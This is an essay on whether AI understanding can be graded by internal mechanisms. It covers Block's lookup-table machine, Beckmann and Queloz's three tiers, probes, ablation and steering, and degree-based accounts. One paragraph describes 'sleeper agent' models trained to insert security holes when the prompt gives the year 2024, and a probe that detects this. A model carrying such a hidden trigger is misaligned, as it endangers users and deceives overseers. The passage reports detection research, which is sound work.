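# Grading machine understanding by internal mechanisms: concepts, world states and principles

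## Why anyone looks inside a model to decide whether it understands

Philosophers and computer scientists debate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand, if anything, and how anyone could tell. Developers mostly go by performance. They take a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, as a sign that the system understands language, say, or medicine. Some philosophers and researchers propose to go by what happens inside the system instead. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behavior by its internal parts and the algorithms it has learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), for instance, ranks understanding in three tiers (concepts, facts, principles) and ties each tier to a kind of internal organization.

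### Two ways to predict a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object drops in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured falls and returns the entry that matches the input. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION scores lower because its formula leaves out air resistance, while LOOK-UP's entries include its effect because they come from real drops.

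Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all these facts but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because she thinks good performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how falls come about that LOOK-UP's table captures only implicitly, if at all.

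They disagree about whether a test score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. A high thermometer reading is only evidence of an infection, so a doctor who finds no infection will discount it. If a test score is evidence in the same way, then what we find inside the system can give us reason to overrule it. But if performance simply is understanding, LOOK-UP wins by seven points regardless of what anyone finds inside. Chen and colleagues complain that people who report benchmark scores often don't make clear which view they hold.

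Dr Decode holds what is called a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or algorithms. On the rival ability-based account, it consists in what a system can do across a range of cases. People who hold either view may have reason to look inside a model. Someone who cares only about abilities still has to predict, from a finite number of trials, how a system will do on the next one, and its inner workings are a good basis for that prediction.

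The example supports Dr Decode's view less than it first appears to. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 meters, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table has entries only for whole seconds. EQUATION therefore also does better on an ability-based account that counts new cases, without any appeal to its internal structure. Testing whether internal structure matters in its own right requires two systems that behave equally well in every case and differ only in how they do it.

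### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block had already constructed such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought the judge was a weak point. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning keywords into questions, had charmed even people with reason to be skeptical. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. So Block removed the judge and gave his opponents the best definition he could find for them, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralyzed person, or a clever person pretending not to be, keeps the capacity without showing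 it.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition. English has finitely many words, and a typist can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In his thought experiment, a very large team lists every such conversation in which one party's replies make sense throughout, and stores the list on tape. The interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would have given them.

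Such a machine would respond sensibly for the whole hour, whatever anyone typed. Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play well against two chess grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

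An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, and he does the calculation himself. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation might take a hundred of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his opponents were offering a definition, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. If they amend it to say that a system must respond sensibly without such a combinatorially explosive search, they concede his point by putting a condition on its internal processing.

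This reply seems right about definitions but helps less with real machines. No table of that size can exist, so a real system that talked sensibly for an hour on any topic would have to do something other than retrieve whole conversations. Block suspected, though, that a smaller table plus a set of tricks might do about as well as an ordinary, easily bored person.

Block's argument also rules out only one kind of internal mechanism. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and that psychologists then discover that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Block thinks that his table machine lacks some "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for solving problems and learning, but he admits that he cannot say much more than that. Anyone who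 wants to grade systems by their mechanisms needs a fuller account of what kind of processing intelligence requires.

Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have revived discussion of Block's machine. Developers train an LLM to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this task determines what the network must achieve but not how. They oppose the skeptical view that an LLM is a practical approximation of the table in Block's machine, and that it has in effect counted how often "dog" and how often "cat" follows "The best pet is a" and continues the text accordingly. Some of the mechanisms that researchers have found are indeed crude, and models do store stretches of their training text word for word. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanism produces the model's output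 on a given task, and expect the answer to vary within a single model.

### Understanding as seeing connections

Many writers turn to epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, for an idea of what the table lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowing single facts. You can know that it is raining just by looking, without any idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding takes more work, and its objects, such as a war, a theory or a machine, have connected parts. Jonathan Kvanvig, one of the philosophers who brought the topic back into epistemology, holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections among pieces of information about it.

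Grimm (2009) gives two everyday cases in *Understanding*. In the first, Paul may know a great deal about the New York subway, including its history and routes, without really knowing the system, because he doesn't know how its parts depend on one another. In the second, you see a woman's knee knock her table and spill her coffee, and you tell a friend. The friend now knows, on good authority, that the knock caused the spill. But nothing you said guarantees that your friend can tell whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Most friends could answer at once, since they know about cups and tables. Grimm claims only that someone can know the cause without being able to answer such questions, and that being able to answer them takes some further mental work.

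Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argues that science advances our understanding through unification, which means bringing many separate cases under one principle. In his view, science derives many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, so we have fewer kinds of things to accept without derivation. Chen and colleagues draw on this tradition to compare the depth of models. They consider a model that contains Newton's laws of motion deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

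LOOK-UP is flawed because its many facts, though correct, have no bearing on one another. If someone erased the line for three seconds, the lines for two and four would not help restore it. EQUATION holds the one relation between time and distance from which all the entries follow, apart from the effects of air. Block's tape is like LOOK-UP, but vastly larger.

This idea does not by itself decide between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, because "grasping" a connection is a metaphor that each can interpret in their own favour. The philosopher James Woodward explains it as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which makes it something a system does. Beckmann and Queloz instead look for internal structures that unify many cases.

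It is also unclear whether the idea carries over to machines. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (Grimm 2006) defends the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and philosophers standardly hold that knowledge requires belief. Whether any AI system has beliefs is controversial. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring representations with the same causal or explanatory content instead of beliefs. Most work on the insides of LLMs proceeds as if that substitution were acceptable.

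### From text to activations

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the computation roughly as follows. The model cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to them.

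The first step is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. In "The river burst its bank," the list for "bank" starts out the same as it would in a sentence about money. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three shorter lists for every position, called a "query," a "key" and a "value." The head compares the query at "bank" with the keys at "bank" and the earlier words, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to the list for "bank." If "river" gets a large weight, the list for "bank" now carries information about rivers. The second step is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately and often helps recall facts.

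Both steps add their results to the running list and do not replace it. If h is the list at one position when it enters a layer, then (leaving out some rescaling)

h′ = h + Attention(h), where attention also draws on the lists at earlier positions,
h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Researchers can record all of them, which nobody can do with a living brain. Because each layer adds to a running total, researchers can also split that total into each part's contribution.

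Reading the numbers is harder because many of the individual numbers, or neurons, respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. A popular but unconfirmed explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share them. This hypothesis has led researchers to look for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to one property or thing and that the network can use. A feature is usually a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers in the list. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each number by its share in the mixture and add up the products. Not every representation fits this description, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

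The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company released in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz report that the feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present, and other bridges produce a weak response at most.

The tool that found it is the sparse autoencoder, a helper network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a very large set. Its first half turns an activation h into a much longer list z; its second half tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimizes

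‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, z might have 32,000 entries, and in some designs only 32 of them may be active at a time. Features are not specified in advance. Researchers, or other language models, name each one afterwards by inspecting the passages on which it is most active. The name is an interpretation, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal role in the model.

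### Why a probe proves less than an intervention

Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that reads that property off a model's activations. To probe for whether a film review is favorable, for example, they run thousands of reviews through the model, save the activations at one layer, and label each review as favorable or not. They then fit a rule that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the review as favorable if the sum is high enough. If the rule also works on new reviews, the activations contain information about whether a review is favorable.

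Even if a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a reviewer liked a film, the model may not use that information. It may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later layers. Or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A flexible enough probe can even learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the model. To check for this last problem, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a margin of only five points, so the 95% is weak evidence that the model encodes the property.

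Barez and colleagues describe a probe that worked extremely well but revealed little about the model's mechanism. Researchers had trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Another team built a simple probe for this hidden behavior. They took the average difference between the model's activations after "yes" and after "no" in answer to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe told the two kinds of prompt apart with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%, which makes it useful for detecting the behavior. Its builders thought, however, that it worked because the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. If so, the probe's success does not show which direction the model itself relies on.

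An intervention goes further. It is a deliberate change to activations or weights, which researchers make in order to see how the output changes. Ablation removes something. If w is the direction that the film-review probe found, one can delete it from an activation h by computing

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and let the model carry on from h̃. If the model can no longer tell praise from complaint, it was probably using what the probe had read. One can also transplant the information: save the part of the activation along w while the model reads a favorable review, put it in place of the same part while the model reads an unfavorable one, and see whether the output warms up. This is activation patching. Steering is cruder and turns a feature up or down. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form,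 it stopped answering that it had none and declared that it was the bridge.

The difference between encoding a structure and using it matters a great deal for model-based accounts of understanding. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in her head. A system has to use an internal structure before that structure can count as understanding, and a probe cannot show that the structure is used.

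Interventions have weaknesses too. Ablation may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or it may do harm because it also damages a neighboring concept. The bridge experiment set a feature to ten times its maximum, a level it never reaches in normal use, so the experiment is good evidence that the feature can drive what Claude writes but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength. Barez and colleagues add that changing a behavior is a much smaller achievement than identifying the mechanism behind it.

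To describe a mechanism, researchers try to find a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. One simple circuit uses two kinds of attention head to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Krantz" and "Ada" appears again some pages later. A head in an early layer has recorded, at the position of "Krantz," that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada," a head in a later layer finds that record and raises the probability that "Krantz" comes next. The same two steps work for a name that never appeared in training, which a table of stored phrases could not handle. In this small respect the circuit resembles EQUATION more than LOOK-UP. Researchers commonly accept a proposed circuit when it reproduces the model's performance on a set of examples of the behavior, but it may still be only one of several mechanisms that contribute.

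## The three-tier account: concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what an LLM can connect. In conceptual understanding, it can connect the many appearances of one thing, which gives it something like a concept. In state-of-the-world understanding, it can connect one concept with another, which gives it a fact. In principled understanding, the highest tier, it can connect an array of facts through a rule that generates them. Their paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026, pairs each tier with something researchers can look for inside a network: features for concepts, links between features for facts, and circuits for principles.

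### What each tier requires

On this account, a model has conceptual understanding of a thing when it has formed a feature that responds to the thing in different forms. The word "cat," the German "Katze" and a description of a small purring animal are quite different strings of text. If they all push a model's activations in the same direction, the model is treating them as one thing, much as a person does when applying one concept to all three. To establish this, researchers need to find a direction that responds to the thing in many forms and to little else, and show by intervention that changing the feature changes the output. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the leading example because researchers have both kinds of evidence for it.

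Training gives a model only the features that help it predict text. It learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if that improves its predictions of the next token. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to the philosopher John Dewey's view that an idea is tested by the consequences of acting on it. As a result, many features match no human concept, and others concern the model's own tasks, such as recognizing a request to summarize or refusing to answer.

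Concepts also come with links to other concepts. Someone who doesn't realize that bachelors are unmarried doesn't have the concept of a bachelor. Links like this one hold because of what a concept means, so they belong to conceptual understanding. State-of-the-world understanding begins with links that hold because of how things happen to be. Marie Curie was a physicist but might have become a painter, so a model that links her to physics has learned something about the world.

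The model stores most such links in its MLP layers. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays." An attention head first carries the "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan," so that one list of numbers contains both. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. A neuron in the MLP can then compute

n = max(0, m + j − 1.5),

where m and j are the strengths of "Michael" and "Jordan." With both names present, n is 0.5. With only one it is 0, so neither Michael Jackson nor the river Jordan sets it off. The MLP multiplies n by a fixed set of outgoing weights and adds the result to the running list. If those weights point along the "basketball" direction, the model has recalled that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Negative weights push a feature down, which lets a model record that something is not the case. In real models the same work is spread over many neurons. Interventions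 confirm that MLP layers do most of the recalling, usually at the position where the text names the subject.

Those weights stay fixed after training, so Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of state-of-the-world understanding static. In the dynamic kind, a model updates its representation of the world's state as it reads. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and whose activations track the discs on the board. The evidence comes from editing this internal board and checking whether the model's next move is legal on the edited version.

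A model reaches principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized examples and runs a procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of cases. The main example is a tiny network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorized its training examples and later developed a procedure that also worked for sums it had never seen. To show that a model has this kind of understanding, researchers have to work out what the circuit behind the procedure computes. They then have to remove the circuit to see how the model does on memory alone, and remove everything else to see how the circuit does by itself.

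Principles are the top tier because they generalize furthest beyond the cases a system has encountered. *Why We Care about Understanding*, a companion paper by the same authors, argues that people value understanding because it makes competence robust.

### Why a model gets no overall grade

Beckmann and Queloz think that treating LLM understanding as a yes-or-no question lumps together mechanisms of very different quality. Because a single model often runs several of these mechanisms at once, Beckmann and Queloz judge its understanding task by task.

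*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a later paper by the same authors, gives a practical reason for this. It considers a doctor who must decide whether to trust an unexpected diagnosis from an AI model. A general verdict about LLMs doesn't help her, since it applies equally to good and bad diagnoses. The model's 95% score on a medical benchmark helps only if her patient resembles the patients in the benchmark. But she consulted the model because the case was unusual, and she would need to know the disease to say which other cases are relevantly similar. She wants to know whether the model got from the symptoms to the diagnosis by way of the disease or by way of phrases that often occur together.

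Researchers at Anthropic have traced such a route in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the case of a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to check for. The model's first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the researchers had not mentioned in the prompt.

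To find out how the model reached its answer, the researchers used a second network, called a transcoder, that reproduces the model's computation with a small number of active features. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones and kept only the strongest connections to map the routes from prompt to answer. An important route ran from the symptoms in the prompt through features for preeclampsia to "visual disturbances," whereas mere word association would have linked the symptoms directly to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis it had also represented, a disorder of the bile ducts.

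That is good evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, because the model's answer depended on a link between a disease and its symptoms. But the evidence covers one prompt, and the map only approximates the model's computation, so Queloz and Beckmann say that it supports trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. Claims of understanding about one task at a time are testable but narrow, so anyone who wants to rely on a model across a whole field would need many such findings, or a mechanism general enough to cover the field.

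### Does each tier rest on the one below?

Beckmann and Queloz describe their tiers as a hierarchy, and in one sense they are. A model needs concepts to represent facts, because facts link concepts, and it needs facts to grasp a principle, because principles unify facts. This ordering might suggest that a system at the top tier has also mastered the other two.

The modular addition network, the authors' clearest case of principled understanding, does not fit that expectation well. It represents the numbers it adds, so it may have a thin form of conceptual understanding. But it has no state-of-the-world understanding by the authors' definition, which covers only links that could have been otherwise, because 9 + 5 on a clock face must equal 2. During training, the general procedure also replaced the sums the network had memorized.

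They could reply that "fact" has a wider sense at the top tier, where they call the network's training sums facts that a principle connects. The hierarchy would then still order what connects what within one subject. But we couldn't infer from a system's grasp of a principle in one subject that it has a good stock of concepts or facts in general. A network confined to clock arithmetic can reach the top tier while understanding far less, by any ordinary standard, than a model that knows a million facts and no general rule.

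Evidence from an LLM shows how the tiers can work together. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 into February. This requires the concept of June, the fact that June is the sixth month, and a general procedure for adding, which operates on material from the lower tiers.

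Models also represent the months as twelve positions on a circle, where counting past December leads back to January. The researchers had expected Llama to use this circle for these sums, but it uses ordinary numbers instead. So even when a model has a representation well suited to a principle, its circuit for that principle may use another one.

Another experiment suggests that the upper tiers can be separated. Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how sharply a model's average error rises when a weight changes, to distinguish weights that matter across many inputs from those that matter only for particular ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that removing the narrowly used weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. The model could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. General procedures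 therefore don't seem to depend on the whole store of facts. But the lost facts and the surviving reasoning concerned different things, so the experiment doesn't show whether a principle could survive the loss of the facts it unifies.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) is the most direct published assessment of the framework. Wu accepts that the modular addition network applies a real procedure to new sums, but asks what else we can conclude from this. In Wu's thought experiment, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and use the same method to find the shortest route, so they give the same answer to every question about the map. Both then receive a full set of reports about which places are connected in a different network of places. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed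 this difference, because using a map and making one are separate abilities.

The top tier is ambiguous between discovering a principle and applying one. Beckmann and Queloz say that a model "discovers" the circuit that connects its facts, but the discovery happened during training, and the finished network can only apply the result. They recognize this and borrow a distinction from psychology. In their terms, the network has "crystallized" understanding of one principle, whereas "fluid" understanding would mean working out a new principle when faced with a new kind of problem. They use ARC to illustrate fluid understanding. ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

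Wu agrees that ARC tests something the addition circuit does not, but adds that success on it may not be due to the model alone. In some successful systems, the model proposes many candidate programs and other software checks them against the examples. Wu also separates learning a rule from a full description, learning it from examples, choosing which examples to look at, and remembering it later. A system can do well on any of these and badly on another, so Wu declines to rank them as grades. The three tiers leave out such differences, so two systems could both reach the top tier for addition even if only one of them could learn subtraction.

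### The line between concepts and facts

The boundary between the two lower tiers depends on a philosophical distinction between what is true by meaning and what is true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine denied in 1951 that anyone could draw this distinction sharply. Beckmann and Queloz set the dispute aside because they think both sides accept a significant difference between the two kinds of connection, even if the line is blurred.

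Their own example shows how blurred it is. They list being a mammal, having pointy ears and being furry as features that are "definitive" of being a cat. But some cats are hairless, and some have folded ears. Of the three, only being a mammal looks like part of what a cat is, and people had to discover even that by studying animals.

A blurred line between concepts and facts matters more for the three-tier account than for most theories of concepts, because its tiers are supposed to correspond to different kinds of internal organization. An MLP links "cat" to "mammal" the same way it links "Michael Jordan" to "basketball," through weights that activate one feature in response to another. Someone who inspected the weights without knowing what the words mean could not tell which link was conceptual and which was factual.

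The two lower tiers might still differ mechanistically. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a model could make some facts depend on dates, so that a feature for the year 1900 would block the link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, because the bridge had not yet been built, while no date should block the link between "bachelor" and "unmarried." If researchers found that models switch off some links according to context but not others, the two tiers would have the separate internal basis they now lack. As far as the authors know, nobody has tested the suggestion about dates.

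Static and dynamic understanding of facts share the middle tier, but they differ inside the network more than this grouping suggests. A static fact is stored in the weights, while the record of an Othello board exists only in the activations and changes with every move. To update that record, the network must also work out which discs each move flips, which takes either a general procedure or a large collection of local rules. The middle tier therefore already requires some of what the account assigns to the top tier. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) also question whether an accurate record amounts to understanding. They argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could represent states and the changes between them and still lack what people mean by the word.

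*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more broadly that matching features and circuits to everyday mental categories is too fragile unless researchers also test behavior across realistic settings. The cat example partly supports this, because the label "conceptual" came from knowledge about cats and not from anything in the network.

### Whether the induction head belongs at the top

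The circuit described earlier, which continues "Ada" with "Krantz" because the text did so before, is called an induction head, after the second of its two attention heads. Researchers at Anthropic identified it in 2021 in a toy transformer with two layers. Larger models also search the text for what followed a word last time, though the evidence for this is mostly behavioral. Some heads match words loosely, for instance by pairing a word with its translation.

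Beckmann and Queloz stress that the procedure works regardless of content, even on strings of random tokens. They call it an important first step toward principled understanding but say it falls short because it does not connect facts.

Under the three-tier account, a model shows principled understanding when it implements a procedure that generates the correct outputs for an entire class of inputs and doesn't merely memorize them. An induction head does this for repeated sequences, so by this criterion it should qualify. Its exclusion therefore rests on the further requirement that a principle connect facts, which has some merit. On a clock face, 9 + 5 must equal 2, and turning the hand by nine hours and then five shows why. An induction head that predicts "Krantz" after "Ada" copies an association without representing any reason for it to hold, and the prediction is wrong if the text has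 turned to Ada Lovelace.

The authors don't apply the requirement consistently. The circuits they cite in support of principled understanding in LLMs include one that completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and another that handles multiple-choice questions. Both seem to connect facts about as little as the induction head does, so it is hard to see why they would count toward the top tier when the induction head doesn't. If they don't count, the strongest remaining examples are arithmetical, and the case for principled understanding in LLMs is narrower than the long list of known circuits suggests.

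*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) grades understanding by degree rather than in tiers, but it separates two questions that are useful here: whether LLMs understand language, and whether that gives them any understanding of the world. An induction head captures the regularity that texts repeat themselves. This could count as a very modest principle about text while adding nothing to a model's understanding of people called Ada.

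In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann drop the tiers. They treat features, connections and circuits as parts of what they call sound circuitry, meaning mechanisms whose internal states match the structure of a subject closely enough to give reliable answers on a given task. They assess a model's understanding by its depth, which grows with the accuracy and generality of those mechanisms, and by its hold, which is how reliably the right mechanism activates and controls the output. In these terms, an induction head could be sound circuitry for continuing repeated text, whether or not it embodies a principle.

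## Accounts that grade understanding by the quality of an internal model

Depth and hold come in degrees. Before Queloz and Beckmann, Tamir and Shech (2023) also graded machine understanding without fixed steps. They took three factors from the philosophical literature on understanding and proposed ways to look for each in neural networks. A system can have each factor to a greater or lesser extent.

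### Three factors and how to measure them

The first factor is reliable and robust performance. A child who can point out every cat in the neighborhood may have memorized them. If she also recognizes a cat that moved in yesterday, she is reliable in Tamir and Shech's sense, and if she recognizes cats in cartoons, a related but new task, she is robust. The second factor is that she represents the relevant information and little else, so she still recognizes a cat when it wears a new collar. The third is a well-structured representation. Tamir and Shech compare a driver who has memorized directions for every pair of places in a city with one who has learned a map. The directions repeat the same streets many times, while the map holds each street once, and only the driver with the map can work out a detour when a road closes.

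Reliability and robustness are fairly easy to measure in a network. A reliable network makes few errors on new examples from the same source as its training data, and a robust one needs little extra training to take on a related task. To measure relevance, Tamir and Shech use an idea called the information bottleneck. Let x be the input, y the correct answer and h the activations of one layer. A good layer keeps

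H(y | h) + β I(x; h)

low. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know h. The second is the amount of information that h still carries about the input, and β sets how much that counts. To keep both low, a layer that processes photographs of cats has to hold on to whatever separates cats from dogs and discard the lighting and the angle. Achille and Soatto found this effect in 2018 when they covered parts of images with irrelevant objects. When they gave the second term more weight, the network kept less information about those objects as its performance on new images approached its best.

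For structure, Tamir and Shech point to disentanglement, in which separate dimensions of a representation stand for separate properties. In some networks that generate pictures of chairs, changing one internal number rotates the chair, another makes it larger, and a third alters its legs.

The measure of relevance is hard to apply. In a network with no randomness, I(x; h) is typically infinite or constant, so researchers have to add noise or use another workaround to estimate it. Relevance also depends on the task, and almost any detail may matter to an LLM's task, since it has to continue any text.

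Tamir and Shech imagine a gate that should open only for cats. A heat sensor tuned to the warmth of a cat and an image-recognition network might do equally well until a cat-sized dog arrives. If the network keeps the gate shut, and its layers separate cats from dogs while ignoring the background, they would say it is closer than the sensor to a human gatekeeper's understanding, but not that it understands. They treat the three factors as evidence of understanding and leave open what understanding consists in. Both Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could therefore accept their list.

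### What a degree of understanding is

Freeborn does say what understanding consists in, although he offers his account as a definition of one useful kind and not as an analysis of the everyday word. He explains degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars and could predict where it would be next by interpolating between them. Freeborn credits him with a little understanding. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but had to accept the ellipse as a basic fact. Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but could not say why it was the square. Carl Friedrich Gauss offered a reason. An influence that spreads evenly from a point passes through larger and larger spheres, and a sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the strength at any one place is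 proportional to

1 / 4πr².

At twice the distance, the same influence spreads over four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong. Understanding deepened each time someone used a broader model to derive what their predecessor had simply accepted.

Freeborn ties the degree of understanding to how compactly a model captures the stable regularities of its subject and to how many kinds of change its predictions remain accurate under. Both increase together in the astronomers' case, but they need not in general, and he gives no rule for ranking a compact model that works in a narrow range against a less compact one that works more widely.

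Researchers have since found that a neural network can learn to describe orbits, as Kepler did, without learning the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues reported that a transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately but showed little sign of Newtonian mechanics when they tested how it extrapolated. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of this failure to the input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and did so only roughly. Liu's team entered the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses.

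To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of past positions that the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law needs only the last two positions:

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − (GM r_now / |r_now|³) Δt²,

where GM is the strength of the Sun's pull. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve. With a short one, it developed internal representations of the force. The same orbits can therefore lead a network to either model, and a network's accuracy on them doesn't reveal which one it has learned. But Liu and colleagues shortened the history because they already knew that Newton's law works this way, so they supplied some of the insight themselves.

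### Four conditions and whose competence counts

In Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions. One of his examples is a physics student who predicts how many nuclei in a radioactive sample have not yet decayed. She uses the equation

dN/dt = −λN,

which makes the rate of decay proportional to the number N that remain.

The first condition is that the system contains a model adequate for its purpose. The student's equation is adequate even though it treats decay as smooth, while real nuclei decay at random. The second is that the model tracks the property without memorizing it. Freeborn tests this by changing things that shouldn't matter and checking that the prediction stays about the same, as an image classifier should still find the cat when the lighting changes. The third condition requires what he calls bridge principles,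 stable links between the terms of the model and things in the world. The student's t stands for time on the laboratory clock, and she sets λ from a measured half-life. In a neural network, the bridge principles include the rules that turn a situation into input and the output into a prediction. The fourth condition is that the system can use its model to derive claims about the property.

This last condition excludes a researcher's probe. A probe might read the position of every disc from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. This would show that the activations contain the information, but the probe belongs to the researcher and doesn't affect how well the network plays. Freeborn counts a procedure as the system's own only if it is fixed at deployment, runs automatically and forms part of the system's competence. Othello-GPT still passes,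 because its moves depend on its record of the board whether or not anyone reads that record.

On this view, understanding belongs to the whole deployed system, including the software that prepares its input and interprets its output. The same network could therefore understand more in one product than in another. That matches how people use these systems, strange as it sounds, since nobody interacts with the weights alone.

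Freeborn distinguishes several kinds of understanding by how the model relates to its target. In structural understanding, relations inside the model match relations in the target. For example, the student's N falls by the same law as the average number of nuclei. In reductive understanding, the system derives the property from a more fundamental theory, as a physicist might derive the decay equation from the structure of the nucleus. Causal understanding requires a model that predicts the effects of interventions. Such a model represents P(p | do(X = x)), the probability of p if someone sets X to x, and not merely P(p | X = x), its probability when X happens to be x. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely.

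Freeborn looks for structural understanding in neural networks and does not develop an account of causal understanding. His standard is easier to meet than James Woodward's, since a network could satisfy all four of Freeborn's conditions and still get what-if questions wrong.

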